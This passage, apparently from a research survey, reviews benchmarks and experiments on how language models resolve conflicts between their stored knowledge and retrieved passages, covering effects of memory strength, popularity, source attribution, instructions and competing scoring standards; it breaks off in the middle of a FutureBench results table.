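In the first of two further experiments that changed the passages, the researchers masked the stored answer by replacing its first token with a space. On Natural Questions, the share of kept answers fell from 1.4% to 0.7%, but the share of correct answers did not rise, going from 79.6% to 79.3%. The model mostly switched to other wrong answers, which suggests that it had trouble reading these passages anyway.

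In the second experiment, they added the stored answer after the passage, labeled "Unrelated text". Llama 2 7B then kept its answer much more often. The largest rise was on SQuAD, from 0.4% to 12.0%, and accuracy on SQuAD fell from 90.3% to 77.3%. This is better evidence that mentioning the stored answer causes errors, but another name of the same type might also have distracted the model. Adding such a name to the same passages would show how much of the effect depends on the stored answer.

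Parametric bias may also help explain why the models Xie and colleagues tested kept their stored answers far more often when the prompt contained evidence for both sides, because the passage supporting the stored answer put that answer into the prompt.

### DRUID: evidence from a web search

The passages in these datasets always contain the right answer, but a real search often returns text that does not settle the question. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) included such text in DRUID, the dataset they introduced in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They collected 1,329 English claims from seven fact-checking sources, covering science, politics and several countries. For each claim, they gathered up to five pieces of evidence. One was the summary from the fact-checking article. The others came from the top 20 results on Google and Bing,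 which they split into paragraphs and ranked by relevance. Two crowd workers then judged whether each piece supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The dataset contains 5,490 pairs of claims and evidence.

About half of the automatically retrieved passages had no clear stance or too little information to judge the claim. Synthetic conflict tests leave out such passages.

Conflicts were also less frequent than in synthetic data. The verdicts Llama 3.1 8B gave without seeing evidence contradicted 97% of the supporting passages in CounterFact, a dataset of short false statements made from templates, 71% of the refuting passages in ConflictQA, and 58% of the supporting passages in DRUID. The paper describes conflicts as rare in retrieved data, which is hard to reconcile with 58%, although the rate would be lower if it included passages without a clear stance. Xie and colleagues built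 ConflictQA's conflicts around the answers of older models, which is probably why its rate is below 100%.

Hagström and colleagues measured how far the evidence moved a model's probabilities for three verdicts: "True", "False" and "None". Their score, ACU (accumulated context usage), divides each change by the largest change possible in that direction:

Δ(*t*) = (*after* − *before*) / (1 − *before*) if the probability of *t* rises

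Δ(*t*) = (*after* − *before*) / *before* if it falls

ACU is the average of the three values, after reversing the sign for the verdicts that the evidence should make less likely. Suppose refuting evidence raises the probability of "False" from 0.30 to 0.60, lowers "True" from 0.60 to 0.30 and leaves "None" at 0.10. The values are 0.43, −0.50 and 0, so ACU is (0.43 + 0.50 + 0) / 3 = 0.31. A negative score means the model's probabilities shifted against the evidence overall.

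Several effects from the synthetic datasets were weaker in DRUID or disappeared:

- In CounterFact and ConflictQA, supporting evidence had a much larger effect than refuting evidence, which often moved the model in the wrong direction. Models rarely moved away from the evidence in DRUID, and supporting evidence had a smaller effect.
- In ConflictQA, models used supporting passages more when they shared more words with the claim. This correlation was low in DRUID.
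- References to external sources made little difference in either dataset.

As in ConflictQA, Llama did make less use of refuting passages when they were long. In DRUID, both models also made more use of refuting evidence from fact-checking sites, perhaps because these sites address the claim directly and argue assertively.

ACU measures how much a passage changes a model's probabilities. If a model is already confident that a claim is false and refuting evidence leaves its probabilities unchanged, the score is zero even though the model agrees with the evidence. Some of the difference between DRUID and the synthetic datasets may therefore arise because real passages agree with the model more often. The study tested only Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. *CUB* (2025) has since used DRUID, CounterFact and Natural Questions to compare techniques for improving how models use context.

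### Real passages that contradict each other

Wikipedia editors use warning tags to mark articles that contradict themselves or other articles. Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024), in *WikiContradict*, examined 261 of these tags and judged 130 valid. From the valid tags, they wrote 253 questions, each with two contradictory passages and two answers. In one pair, one passage gives the number of monks who know the recipe for Chartreuse as two, and the other gives it as three. In 36% of the pairs, the reader has to infer the contradiction. For example, one passage gives the number of survivors from the sinking of the *Lusitania*, while the other gives two figures that the reader must subtract to get that number.

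The researchers graded five models' answers to 48 of the questions. Given a single passage, the models gave that passage's answer 83% to 98% of the time. Given both passages, they reported both answers without preferring one, as required, for only 2% to 10% of the questions. An instruction to take contradictions into account raised Llama 3 70B's score from 10.4% to 43.8%, but GPT-4's only from 6.3% to 10.4%.

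Hou and colleagues attribute GPT-4's small gain to "stubborn" reliance on its own knowledge. As evidence, they point out that when GPT-4 saw only the second passage, it gave that passage's answer 87.8% of the time, compared with 92.7% for Llama 3 70B. This is a difference of two questions, 36 versus 38 out of 41. Mistral 7B gave the passage's answer to 34 questions, fewer than GPT-4.

Without a passage, the models gave at least one of the two answers for 37.5% to 60.4% of the questions. The team takes this as evidence that the models' knowledge overlaps with Wikipedia, but about half of the benchmark's questions are yes/no, and any definite answer to one of those matches one of the passages. Some overlap is still likely because Wikipedia is a common source of training data. The team notes that developers usually strip out the warning tags, leaving the contradictory statements unmarked. A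 model may have learned both versions, in which case either passage could agree with what it learned.

Web searches also return contradictory answers to simple questions. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, took 1,510 questions that earlier annotators had labelled unambiguous and collected up to ten Google results for each. Crowd workers found more than one possible answer in the results for about 25% of the questions. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Sonnet and Phi-3 Medium scored 9 to 17 points lower on those questions than on the others.

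The conflict may not have caused the whole difference, because some kinds of question produce conflicting results more often and may also be harder. Almost 40% of "how" questions had conflicting results, compared with about 20% of "who" questions. When the results conflicted, GPT-4o mini did better on "who" questions than on questions about times and places. Liu and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge about well-known people helped the model choose between the answers. Testing this would require comparing its choices with the answers it gives without search results.

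The figure of 25% may also include apparent conflicts, because the workers saw only Google's short snippets. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, give the example of "When did Toyota first come?" The snippets offer 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles show that these dates refer to different events in the company's history. The team therefore used longer excerpts for its own benchmark, in which expert annotators sorted the results for 458 questions by type of disagreement:

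| Relation between the search results | Questions |
|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 |
| Different but compatible answers | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 |
| Outdated information | 62 |
| Misinformation | 5 |

Cattan and colleagues chose questions likely to produce disagreement, so their proportions differ from those in ordinary searches. Even so, outdated information was about twelve times as common as misinformation, perhaps because search engines demote unreliable pages. Tests with invented false passages therefore represent a case that seems rare in normal search results, though it may be more common when someone deliberately plants false documents.

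### How the stored answer affects the choice

Chen, Zhang and Choi had suggested that a model uses its stored knowledge to break ties between conflicting passages. Health questions provide a test of this with real documents. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, matched 81 yes/no questions about treatments with 920 pairs of web documents, in which one document is right and the other wrong. They told the models to answer from the documents whenever the prompt contained any. The table shows accuracy:

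| Model | No document | Right document | Wrong document | Both, right one first | Both, wrong one first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Meditron3 8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

If the models had used only their stored answers to choose between the two documents, they would have been as accurate with both documents as with none. The results for GPT-4.1 mini and Meditron3, a medical version of Llama 3.1, roughly fit this. But GPT-4o did much better with both documents than with none when the right one came first, so it must have used something in the documents or their order. Llama 3.1 did much worse with both documents than with none.

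Zhang and colleagues conclude that models fail more often by relying too much on stored knowledge than by believing a wrong document. Given the right document, Llama 3.1 still answered incorrectly on 66.5% of the items it had first got wrong. Given the wrong document, it stopped answering correctly on 58.7% of the items it had first got right. But Llama 3.1 had first got far more items right than wrong, so as a share of all items, believing the wrong document was its more common failure, at about 46% compared with 15%.

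In a yes/no test, misreading can also look like reliance on stored knowledge. If a model first answers wrongly and then misreads a document that gives the right answer, the only wrong answer it can give is the same one as before. Llama 3.1 evidently misread some documents, because about 20% of its correct answers became wrong after it read a document that agreed with them.

Tests in several languages show a clearer connection between models' answers and their stored knowledge. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) gives models conflicting evidence in two languages. The models are most accurate when their stored answers are right in both languages and least accurate when they are wrong in both. A wrong stored answer in the language of the question can make a model reject correct evidence in the other language. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) finds that models tend to favour the document in the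 same language as the question. Such tests therefore need to vary the language of the question to separate this preference from the influence of stored knowledge.

### Realism and control

Real documents make a test more representative but its results harder to explain. Kortukov and colleagues used only correct passages, so their test cannot distinguish a model that recognises good evidence from one that follows any passage. *HealthContradict* includes both correct and incorrect documents, but the two documents in a pair can also differ in length, style and source. Its documents average 2,347 words, and the longest has more than 30,000.

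How often the documents are right determines which behaviour is best. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) treats this frequency, *f*, as a variable and finds that existing methods do well with either right or wrong contexts, but not both. For a model that receives one document per question:

accuracy = *f* × (accuracy with right documents) + (1 − *f*) × (accuracy with wrong documents)

Given the health results above, documents would improve GPT-4o's accuracy if more than 39% of them were right. For GPT-4.1 mini and Meditron3, the threshold is about 71%. Llama 3.1 would do better without documents even if all of them were right. These thresholds apply only to similar questions and documents, but they show why a context-following rate is not enough to decide whether to give a model a search tool.

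Editing a real document can restore some control. An experimenter could test a model with the original passage and with a copy that changes only the answer and the details that depend on it. The length, style and apparent source would stay nearly the same, so a difference in the results would be easier to attribute to the answer. Wu and colleagues came close to this in *ClashEval*, although their edits could leave clues to the original answer.

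A model may have seen the original document in training, and editing the document does not solve this problem. The risk is high for real-document benchmarks, since many of their passages come from Wikipedia or older web pages. *HealthContradict* draws partly on C4, a web collection that Google assembled to train language models. If a model was trained on text that places Varnholt Optics in Salzburg, a passage with the same information may only strengthen an answer already in its weights. The model may then seem more responsive to new information than it is. Documents published after the model's training data ended avoid this problem, so some benchmarks use recent events.

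The newest models in the real-document tests described here are GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, so the results may not hold for 2026 models.

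## What makes a model keep or drop its stored answer

When a passage contradicts a model's stored answers, the model keeps some and drops others. Proposed causes include how firmly the model holds the answer, how often the fact changes, how popular its subject is and which source makes the competing claim. In most tests where a difference could appear, models are more likely to keep answers that are firmly held or about popular subjects. The evidence is mixed on whether it matters how often the fact changes, and the form of the prompt can matter more than any of these causes.

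### Strength of memory, measured with paraphrases

A model that gives the same answer to every paraphrase of a question presumably holds that answer more firmly than one whose answers vary. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, combined the rewording and conflicting-context tests to see whether such answers are harder to change. ChatGPT wrote seven paraphrases of each question, and another model checked that they were equivalent. The team then asked the paraphrased questions without a passage and grouped the answers by meaning.

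The score for memory strength is semantic entropy with the sign reversed, calculated over answers to different wordings of a question instead of repeated samples. Seven identical answers score zero, the maximum, while five answers of "Graz" and two of "Linz" score −0.60.

Li and colleagues sorted the questions into four bands by score. The top band, from −0.25 to 0, contains only questions with unanimous answers, because a single deviating answer gives a score of −0.41. They then gave each model one sentence supporting a contrary answer and had it choose between the stored answer, the contrary one and "Uncertain". The contrary answer could not match any answer the model had given to a paraphrase, which avoids false conflicts where the sentence agrees with the model's answer to another wording.

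The questions came from PopQA and Natural Questions, and the six models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. On both datasets, every model kept its stored answer more often when its memory was stronger. GPT-4 kept 50.0% of its stored answers on Natural Questions, where models' memories were generally stronger, and 13.3% on PopQA.

Part of this trend may come from how the test records the stored answer. If a model might give any of three names, the test records only one of them, so the model would choose that name less often even without a passage. Giving the model the same options without the passage would show how much of the trend this explains.

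Memory strength is also a weaker predictor of differences between models and between types of question, so something else must account for them. Claude 3.5 had a strong memory but kept only 2.0% of its stored answers on Natural Questions, choosing "Uncertain" 41.6% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B had the weakest memory and kept 26.4%. ChatGPT was more consistent about dates than about people, yet it kept only 9.2% of its dates, compared with 24.5% of its names.

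### Facts that change

Training text may contain several versions of a fact that changes over time. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) used Wikidata edits as a sign that a fact had changed. They took 2,500 "static" questions from PopQA, whose answers nobody had edited, and 2,495 "temporal" ones, whose answers had been edited up to 23 times. They added 694 disputed questions from Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects, where editors had reversed one another's changes.

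Each question came with real Wikipedia text. For the static and temporal questions, the researchers also made a copy of the text that replaced the answer with a similar name. The disputed questions had a passage for each side. The table shows how often three models with about 7 billion parameters switched to the supplied answer, and how often they repeated a stored answer that contradicted it.

| Facts | Llama 2: switched / kept | Mistral: switched / kept | Qwen2: switched / kept |
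|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 78.4% / 6.2% | 70.5% / 5.4% | 61.5% / 6.9% |
| Temporal | 61.0% / 9.4% | 51.6% / 7.0% | 44.8% / 7.5% |
| Disputed | 63.8% / 9.4% | 62.5% / 6.5% | 59.5% / 7.4% |

Marjanović and colleagues conclude that the facts that change most are the hardest to update with a passage. The models switched to the supplied answer 17 to 19 percentage points less often for temporal facts than for static ones, but they kept their stored answers only 0.6 to 3.2 points more often. Most of the drop in switching must therefore come from answers that matched neither. With a passage, Llama 2 gave such answers for about 9% of static items and 24% of temporal ones. The temporal passages may have been harder to read, or the questions less clear.

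The team also compared possible predictors of persuasion within the temporal questions, using a version of the persuasion score that groups sampled answers by meaning. For Llama 2, this score had a correlation of −0.27 with the number of edits and almost none (0.003) with the uncertainty of the model's answers. A regression with edits, popularity and uncertainty explained only 14% of the variation.

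Augenstein, who worked on the study, calls changeability the strongest and most consistent negative indicator of persuasion across the models, but the individual regressions are less uniform. For Mistral, the popularity of the answer had a slightly larger effect than the number of edits (−0.06 compared with −0.05). For Qwen2, the largest effect was the model's remaining uncertainty after it read the passage.

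Marjanović and colleagues' failure to find an effect of uncertainty may not contradict Li and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. Marjanović and colleagues sampled ten answers to one wording, which does not test whether rewording changes the answer. Their formula also uses the probability of each complete answer, which tends to fall as the answer gets longer. Their average entropies were between 10 and 19, whereas an entropy based only on how ten answers divide into groups cannot exceed ln 10, or about 2.3. Long answers may therefore have counted as uncertain even when they agreed with each other.

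It is also unclear whether edits indicate conflict inside the model's memory. When Llama 2 was given no passage, its average entropy was slightly lower for temporal facts (17.4) than for static ones (17.7). Edits may reflect another property of the facts, such as how much attention their subjects receive.

### Popular subjects and earlier answers

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a preprint by a single author, tested newer models on 450 PopQA questions. The author divided them into three equal groups by the Wikipedia page views of their subjects. The supplied answer was a random name of the right type, in a sentence such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." (Gus Trikonis directed that film.)

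Each model received the false statement in three settings, which correspond to the first three columns of results below. In the first, only the statement preceded the question. In the second, the prompt also included a reminder of the answer the model had given without a passage. In the third, that answer appeared as the model's own earlier turn in a conversation, and the user replied with "New source disagrees", the false statement and the question again. The last two columns split the conversation results by popularity. All figures are context-following rates.

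| Model | Statement alone | With a reminder | After its own answer | Least popular third | Most popular third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

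The paper argues that a model defends its stored answer more when it has already committed to it. This is plausible, but only the conversation included the words "New source disagrees", which alerted the model to a conflict. Testing those words without the earlier answer would separate the two effects. Falling rates also do not always mean that a model kept its answer. In the conversation, DeepSeek gave neither answer 25.5% of the time, so it apparently kept its stored answer in only about a fifth of cases.

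Four of the five models resisted the false statement more when the question was about a popular subject. However, the test included questions whose answers the models did not know. Without a passage, they answered between 39.6% and 62.0% of the questions correctly, and a guess about an obscure director is probably easier to override than a known answer. In the reminder setting, Llama followed the false statement 83.0% of the time when its own answer had been wrong and 56.6% when it had been right. The other models showed no significant difference. The main analysis does not control for correctness, so some of the popularity effect may come from knowing the answer.

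Another problem was that some of the random false answers were impossible. One made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE the father of the American senator Rand Paul, and another credited *Breaking Bad* to a director who died decades before the series began. Llama rejected the lone statement for 60 questions, a minority of which had impossible answers. When the author removed all 60, the association between popularity and Llama's behaviour in the conversation fell by about half but remained significant. This was a severe check because most of the 60 questions asked about facts that Llama knew.

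Edit counts had no significant effect once the analysis included popularity (p = 0.89). *Three Regimes* attributes this disagreement with *DYNAMICQA* to the facts tested, which it describes as changing in *DYNAMICQA* and stable in PopQA. But *DYNAMICQA* also took its static and temporal questions from PopQA. A more likely explanation is that *DYNAMICQA* counted edits to the particular fact, while *Three Regimes* counted edits to the subject's whole record. For example, editors may revise Rand Paul's record many times without changing his father's name.

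Some statements in the preprint do not match its own tables or its sources. It gives GPT-5.5's context-following rate for the best-known facts as 94.6%, which is the rate for the least popular third. It quotes the correlation between popularity and persuasion in *DYNAMICQA* as −0.10, but the text of that study gives 0.101. It also credits *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* to Zhang and colleagues, while Fouilhé and colleagues credit it to Li, Chen and Tong.

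### Does the effect of popularity replicate?

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated an experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) on 31 open models. In each prompt, they stated a false capital for a country and then asked for its capital. They paired 218 countries with other countries' capitals, which gave 47,299 prompts. They used the frequency of a country's name in general text as a proxy for its frequency in the training data.

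Seventeen of the 31 models kept their stored answers clearly more often for frequently mentioned countries. Some of the others, including Qwen3 32B, the largest model in the study, showed no such effect. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly, or that their stand-in for its training data does not match the actual data.

A simpler explanation is that Qwen3 32B rarely kept its stored answer, so popularity could make little difference. In a smaller test with the same standard prompt, it gave the true capital only 2.1% of the time. The same limit applies to *Three Regimes*, where Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always followed the false statement when it appeared alone, and popularity made little difference. The effect of popularity therefore recurs across datasets, but a test can detect it only if the model sometimes keeps its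 stored answer.

Larger models also tended to keep their stored answers more often. For capitals, the correlation between model size and the rate of stored answers was 0.48. For authors and company founders, the trend is partly due to smaller models not knowing the answers. Several of them could not name a single author even without a false statement in the prompt, so they had no correct answer to keep.

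### Repeating or rewording the false statement

Li and colleagues also varied the contradicting evidence. These are the shares of stored answers that four of their models kept on Natural Questions:

| Evidence for the contrary answer | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 50.0% | 19.5% | 26.4% | 7.2% |
| The same sentence three times | 17.3% | 22.1% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
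| Three wordings of the sentence | 11.3% | 9.6% | 9.4% | 3.3% |
| Three sentences with added details | 39.9% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 4.8% |

The last row uses slightly fewer questions, but the baseline for those questions was similar. For all four models, three wordings of the claim worked better than exact repetition or added details. Repetition alone had no effect on ChatGPT and very little on Llama 2.

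Li and colleagues present rewording as a way to improve systems that search for documents. It would help when the documents are right, but it could also make a false claim more convincing, because several websites repeating a rumour in their own words would give the model the same kind of evidence.

Fouilhé and colleagues found that exact repetition strongly affected the Pythia models. A second copy of the false statement raised the models' preference for the supplied answer to between 85% and 97%. Repetition has an effect in several model families, but not all.

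Even irrelevant text can change how often a model follows the context. When the researchers put about 100 words on plant cells between the false statement and the question, the rate at which Pythia 2.8B followed the false statement rose from 29% to 93%. In Qwen3 4B, the same text lowered the rate by 28 percentage points. A study that compares short and long passages needs a control with irrelevant text of equal length, because the effect of length alone depends on the model.

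### Who makes the claim

Attributing a passage to a source such as a government agency may make it more convincing to a model, but the model could also prefer the passage because it agrees with a stored answer. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) ruled out the second explanation in *Whose Facts Win?* by inventing both the facts and the sources. They gave 13 open models two tables about a fictional person, organisation or other entity. The tables differed in one detail, such as the location of a headquarters, and the model had to choose between the two values.

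Their score is the change in a value's probability when the sources appear:

source preference = P(*A* | tables with sources) − P(*A* | tables without sources)

Suppose a model gives value A a probability of 0.50 without sources. If the probability rises to 0.62 when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B, the score is 0.12. The team presented every pair in both orders because models often favour an option based on its position.

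All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one labelled as having no source. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

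When the models were asked directly which of two sources was more credible, their answers went significantly against their choices between those sources in 38 of 195 comparisons. Asking a model which source is more credible is therefore an unreliable way to predict which one it will follow.

Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse these preferences. The team reports that a fine-tuning method reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

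Because the models had no stored answers about these entities, the experiment cannot show whether a government label would make a model drop an answer it already has. Adding the same labels to false statements about entities for which the models do have stored answers would test this. The effect may also be weaker in ordinary documents. In the DRUID data, references to outside sources made little difference, although Augenstein notes that models made more use of evidence published after the claim. Real documents from different sources also differ in content and style, so DRUID cannot isolate the effect of the source's name.

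### What training data can change

An experimenter who controls the training data can vary only how often a fact appears, and so test whether frequency makes a model keep its stored answer when the context contradicts it. Comparing popular with obscure facts cannot show that frequency is the cause, because they also differ in other ways.

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) did this with classes of examples, not facts. It compares transformers, the type of network behind current language models, that learned from data in which some classes were more common than others. The frequency of the class with rank *k* was proportional to

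1 / *k*^α

When α was zero, meaning all classes were equally common, the models relied on examples in the prompt and stored nothing about particular classes in their weights. As α rose, they stored the common classes but lost the ability to learn from the prompt. At α = 1, where the most common class appears twice as often as the next, they could do both. Repetition in training can therefore shift a model from using its context to using its weights, at least in this simple task.

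The variety of the training text also matters. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models that learned a fact by repeatedly predicting one statement did much worse on questions that required applying the fact or combining it with others. Training with restatements, questions and implications narrowed the gap to 3–4 points. If varied training also makes answers more consistent across paraphrases, Li and colleagues' results suggest that a conflicting passage should be less likely to change those answers, but this still needs to be tested.

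There is less evidence about inconsistency in the training data. According to *Three Regimes*, Yiran Chen and colleagues (2025) studied repetition, inconsistency and skewed frequencies, and found that models relied more on stored knowledge for facts they were confident about and more on the context for new facts. This second-hand summary does not separate the effect of inconsistency. Su and colleagues showed that contradictory training text makes a model give its original answers less often, but they did not show that it changes how the model responds to a passage in its context. The fictional biographies by Pham and colleagues would be suitable for testing whether it does.

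The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant had mixed effects. Fouilhé and colleagues found that it lowered the rate of stored answers by 12.7 points on average in the Qwen3 family. In the Ministral 3 family, the instruction-following versions gave stored answers 20.9 points more often than the base models, and the reasoning versions gave them 5.0 points less often. All the models received plain text without the chat formatting assistants normally use, so results may differ in ordinary conversations.

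### Option order, question wording and instructions

Some features of a test, such as the order of the answer options, affect the results more than the factors the test is meant to measure. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues always listed the stored answer first, and Llama 2 7B chose it for 0.4% of PopQA questions. When the contrary answer came first, the model chose its stored answer 59.4% of the time. GPT-4's rate on Natural Questions barely changed, from 50.0% to 49.2%. The order therefore affects comparisons between models as well as the rates themselves. Rewording the evidence reduced the share of stored answers with either order, which makes that finding more secure.

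The wording of the question can have an even larger effect. After a false statement about a capital, Qwen3 14B never gave the true capital when asked the standard question. It gave the true capital 71.0% of the time when the prompt ended with the unfinished sentence "The capital of [country] is", and 95.0% when that sentence began with "Of course". "Of course" may suggest that the answer is common knowledge, so adding it is not strictly a paraphrase. Still, testing only one of these wordings could make the same model seem entirely dependent on context or almost unaffected by it. In GPT-2, the rates differed by only 7 to 16 points.

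Instructions produced the largest differences in *Three Regimes*. The paper tested five models on 100 questions with a false document and changed only the instruction. The models almost always followed the document when told to use nothing else. When they were told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6%, Gemini 11.8%, Llama 50.6% and DeepSeek 70.8%. These rates seem to leave out responses that gave neither the document's answer nor the stored one. The second instruction both asked the models to use their own knowledge and warned them about errors, so the test cannot show which mattered more.

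When the models were supposed to rely on their own knowledge, they still followed the false document more often for the least popular subjects than for the most popular ones. Llama's rate fell from 55.9% to 27.3%, and DeepSeek's fell from 76.5% to 39.4%.

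## What the instructions ask for and whether the model reports the conflict

Researchers disagree about how a model should respond to a contradicting passage. Some want it to give the passage's answer, some want it to give the true answer, and others want it to tell the user about the conflict. The right response also depends on the prompt's instructions, which strongly affected the results of *Three Regimes*.

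### Three standards for a correct response

The main reason to follow the passage is that a model's stored knowledge goes out of date. In an example from *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), a model may still say that Argentina has won the World Cup twice after reading a passage that lists three wins. Under Basmov and colleagues' strict definition, a context-faithful model ignores its stored knowledge and responds as it would to a passage about an imaginary subject. FaithEval scores its counterfactual items by a similar standard.

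But passages can be wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* cites a case from May 2024 in which a search engine told users to add glue to pizza sauce and eat one rock a day. Both answers were faithful to the retrieved pages, which were a forum joke and a satirical article. ClashEval therefore counts only the true answer as correct. So does *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), which aims to make models rely on memory when a passage misleads them and on the passage when their memory is outdated.

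A method can do well by one of these standards and badly by the other. Context-aware decoding, from *Trusting Your Evidence*, amplifies the effect of the context on the model's probabilities. A later version, AdaCAD, amplifies it more when the context shifts those probabilities further. *Don't Pick a Winner* tested both on Llama 3.1 8B, using questions with sets of Wikidata facts as context. When the facts were right, AdaCAD raised the model's score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, from 55.7 to 66.8. When the facts were wrong and the model had learned the true answer, the model answered wrongly 19.9% of the time with ordinary decoding, 47.9% with context-aware decoding and 69.7% with AdaCAD. Most of the extra wrong answers replaced abstentions.

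Scoring by truth also requires a decision about abstentions. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one costs *c* points and an abstention scores zero. A model whose answer is right with probability *q* should then answer only if

*q* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

*Don't Pick a Winner* sets *c*, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one, to 1, so the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If *c* were 9, the model should answer only when its probability of being right is above 0.9.

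The third standard, reporting the disagreement, is useful when nobody can tell in advance which source is right. Wang, Feng and colleagues wanted models to point out conflicts and leave the choice to the user, and DisentQA trained a model to give one answer per source. Supporters of this standard differ on whether the model should also take a side. *Task Matters* gives only partial credit to a free-text response that mentions both answers but favors one. Luo and colleagues instead reward a model for correcting a false claim.

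Suppose again that Varnholt Optics, the invented lens maker, is in Graz, that the model has stored this, and that a passage says Salzburg. Four benchmarks would treat its response as follows:

| Response | FaithEval | ClashEval | *Task Matters*, free text | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salzburg. | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct | Conflict not reported |
| Graz. | Wrong | Correct | Partly correct | Conflict not reported |
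| The passage says Salzburg, but the company is in Graz. | Wrong | Correct | Partly correct | Conflict reported |
| The passage says Salzburg, but I have learned that it is Graz. Either could be right. | Wrong | Unclear | Correct | Conflict reported |

Most users would probably find the third response the most helpful, yet it earns full marks on only two of the four benchmarks.

The right standard can also depend on how the prompt phrases a claim. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models on false claims phrased in 19 ways. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most persuasive, while reports of someone else's belief, such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London", were among the least. This difference is reasonable, because a model can treat the report about the brother as true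 and still answer Paris.

### One conflict in five tasks

*Task Matters* tests whether models switch sources when the instructions call for it. Each question comes with a passage that agrees with the model's stored answer, a plausible passage that contradicts it, or an implausible one that does. In one example, the stored answer is that a boulder caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The plausible passage attributes the grooves to Mars's gravity, and the implausible one attributes them to a dance party.

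The same material appears in five tasks. These are the scores for Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sentence that answers the question | 75.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 |
| Answer only from the passage | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Ignore the passage and answer from memory | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Combine the passage with memory | 84.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 |
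| Combine two passages, one on each side | 82.3 | 60.2 | 67.1 |

The second and third rows show accuracy. The others show F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that the model gives.

Conflict hardly affected copying, but it lowered scores in every task that required the model to choose or combine sources. GPT-5.2 had the same difficulty. When it was told to answer from memory, its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction, but only to 71.8% with an implausible one. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones.

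Resisting an implausible claim helps a model when it is asked to answer from memory but hurts when it is asked to answer from the passage. For Qwen 2.5 14B, replacing plausible contradictions with implausible ones raised memory accuracy from 25.7% to 48.4% and lowered passage accuracy from 70.2% to 41.6%. Adding an explanation to the plausible passage instead raised passage accuracy to 85.5% and lowered memory accuracy to 4.1%.

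The F1 scores in the last two rows make the models look better at reporting conflicts than they are. When the sources disagree, the model should give both answers, but giving only one of them still earns an F1 of 67. According to an appendix, when the contradictions were plausible, the 7B model selected both answers and no others for 0.5% of the questions that combined a passage with memory and 1.3% of those with two passages, although the prompt for two passages explicitly allowed contradictory answers.

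More forceful instructions did not reliably help. Replacing "Try to answer" with "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" raised Mistral 7B's average score from 45.7 to 49.5 but lowered OLMo2 7B's from 45.2 to 30.8.

The memory task also measures instruction-following more than accuracy. It counts the stored answer as correct even if the passage has better evidence, and the source datasets contain more than one acceptable answer per question.

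### FutureBench: checking a passage before using it

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, tested whether it helps to ask a model to check a passage before relying on it. They used 3,629 English questions about dated news events and had Gemini 3 Flash write three passages of similar length for each question. One passage supports the true answer, another supports a false answer, and the third does not contain the answer. Each model also answered every question without a passage, which separated the questions it knew from those it didn't.

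The main comparison uses two prompts. "Baseline" tells the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge and, if they conflict, to give the answer it believes. "Verify" tells it to check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from it or abstain. Under Verify, the model may use its own knowledge only to detect obvious contradictions or unsupported claims.

These are the results for 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the models' reported training cutoffs:

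| Model | Gave the false passage's answer: Baseline → Verify | Correct with the true passage: Baseline → Verify |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.9 → 86.8% | 77.4 → 55.9% |
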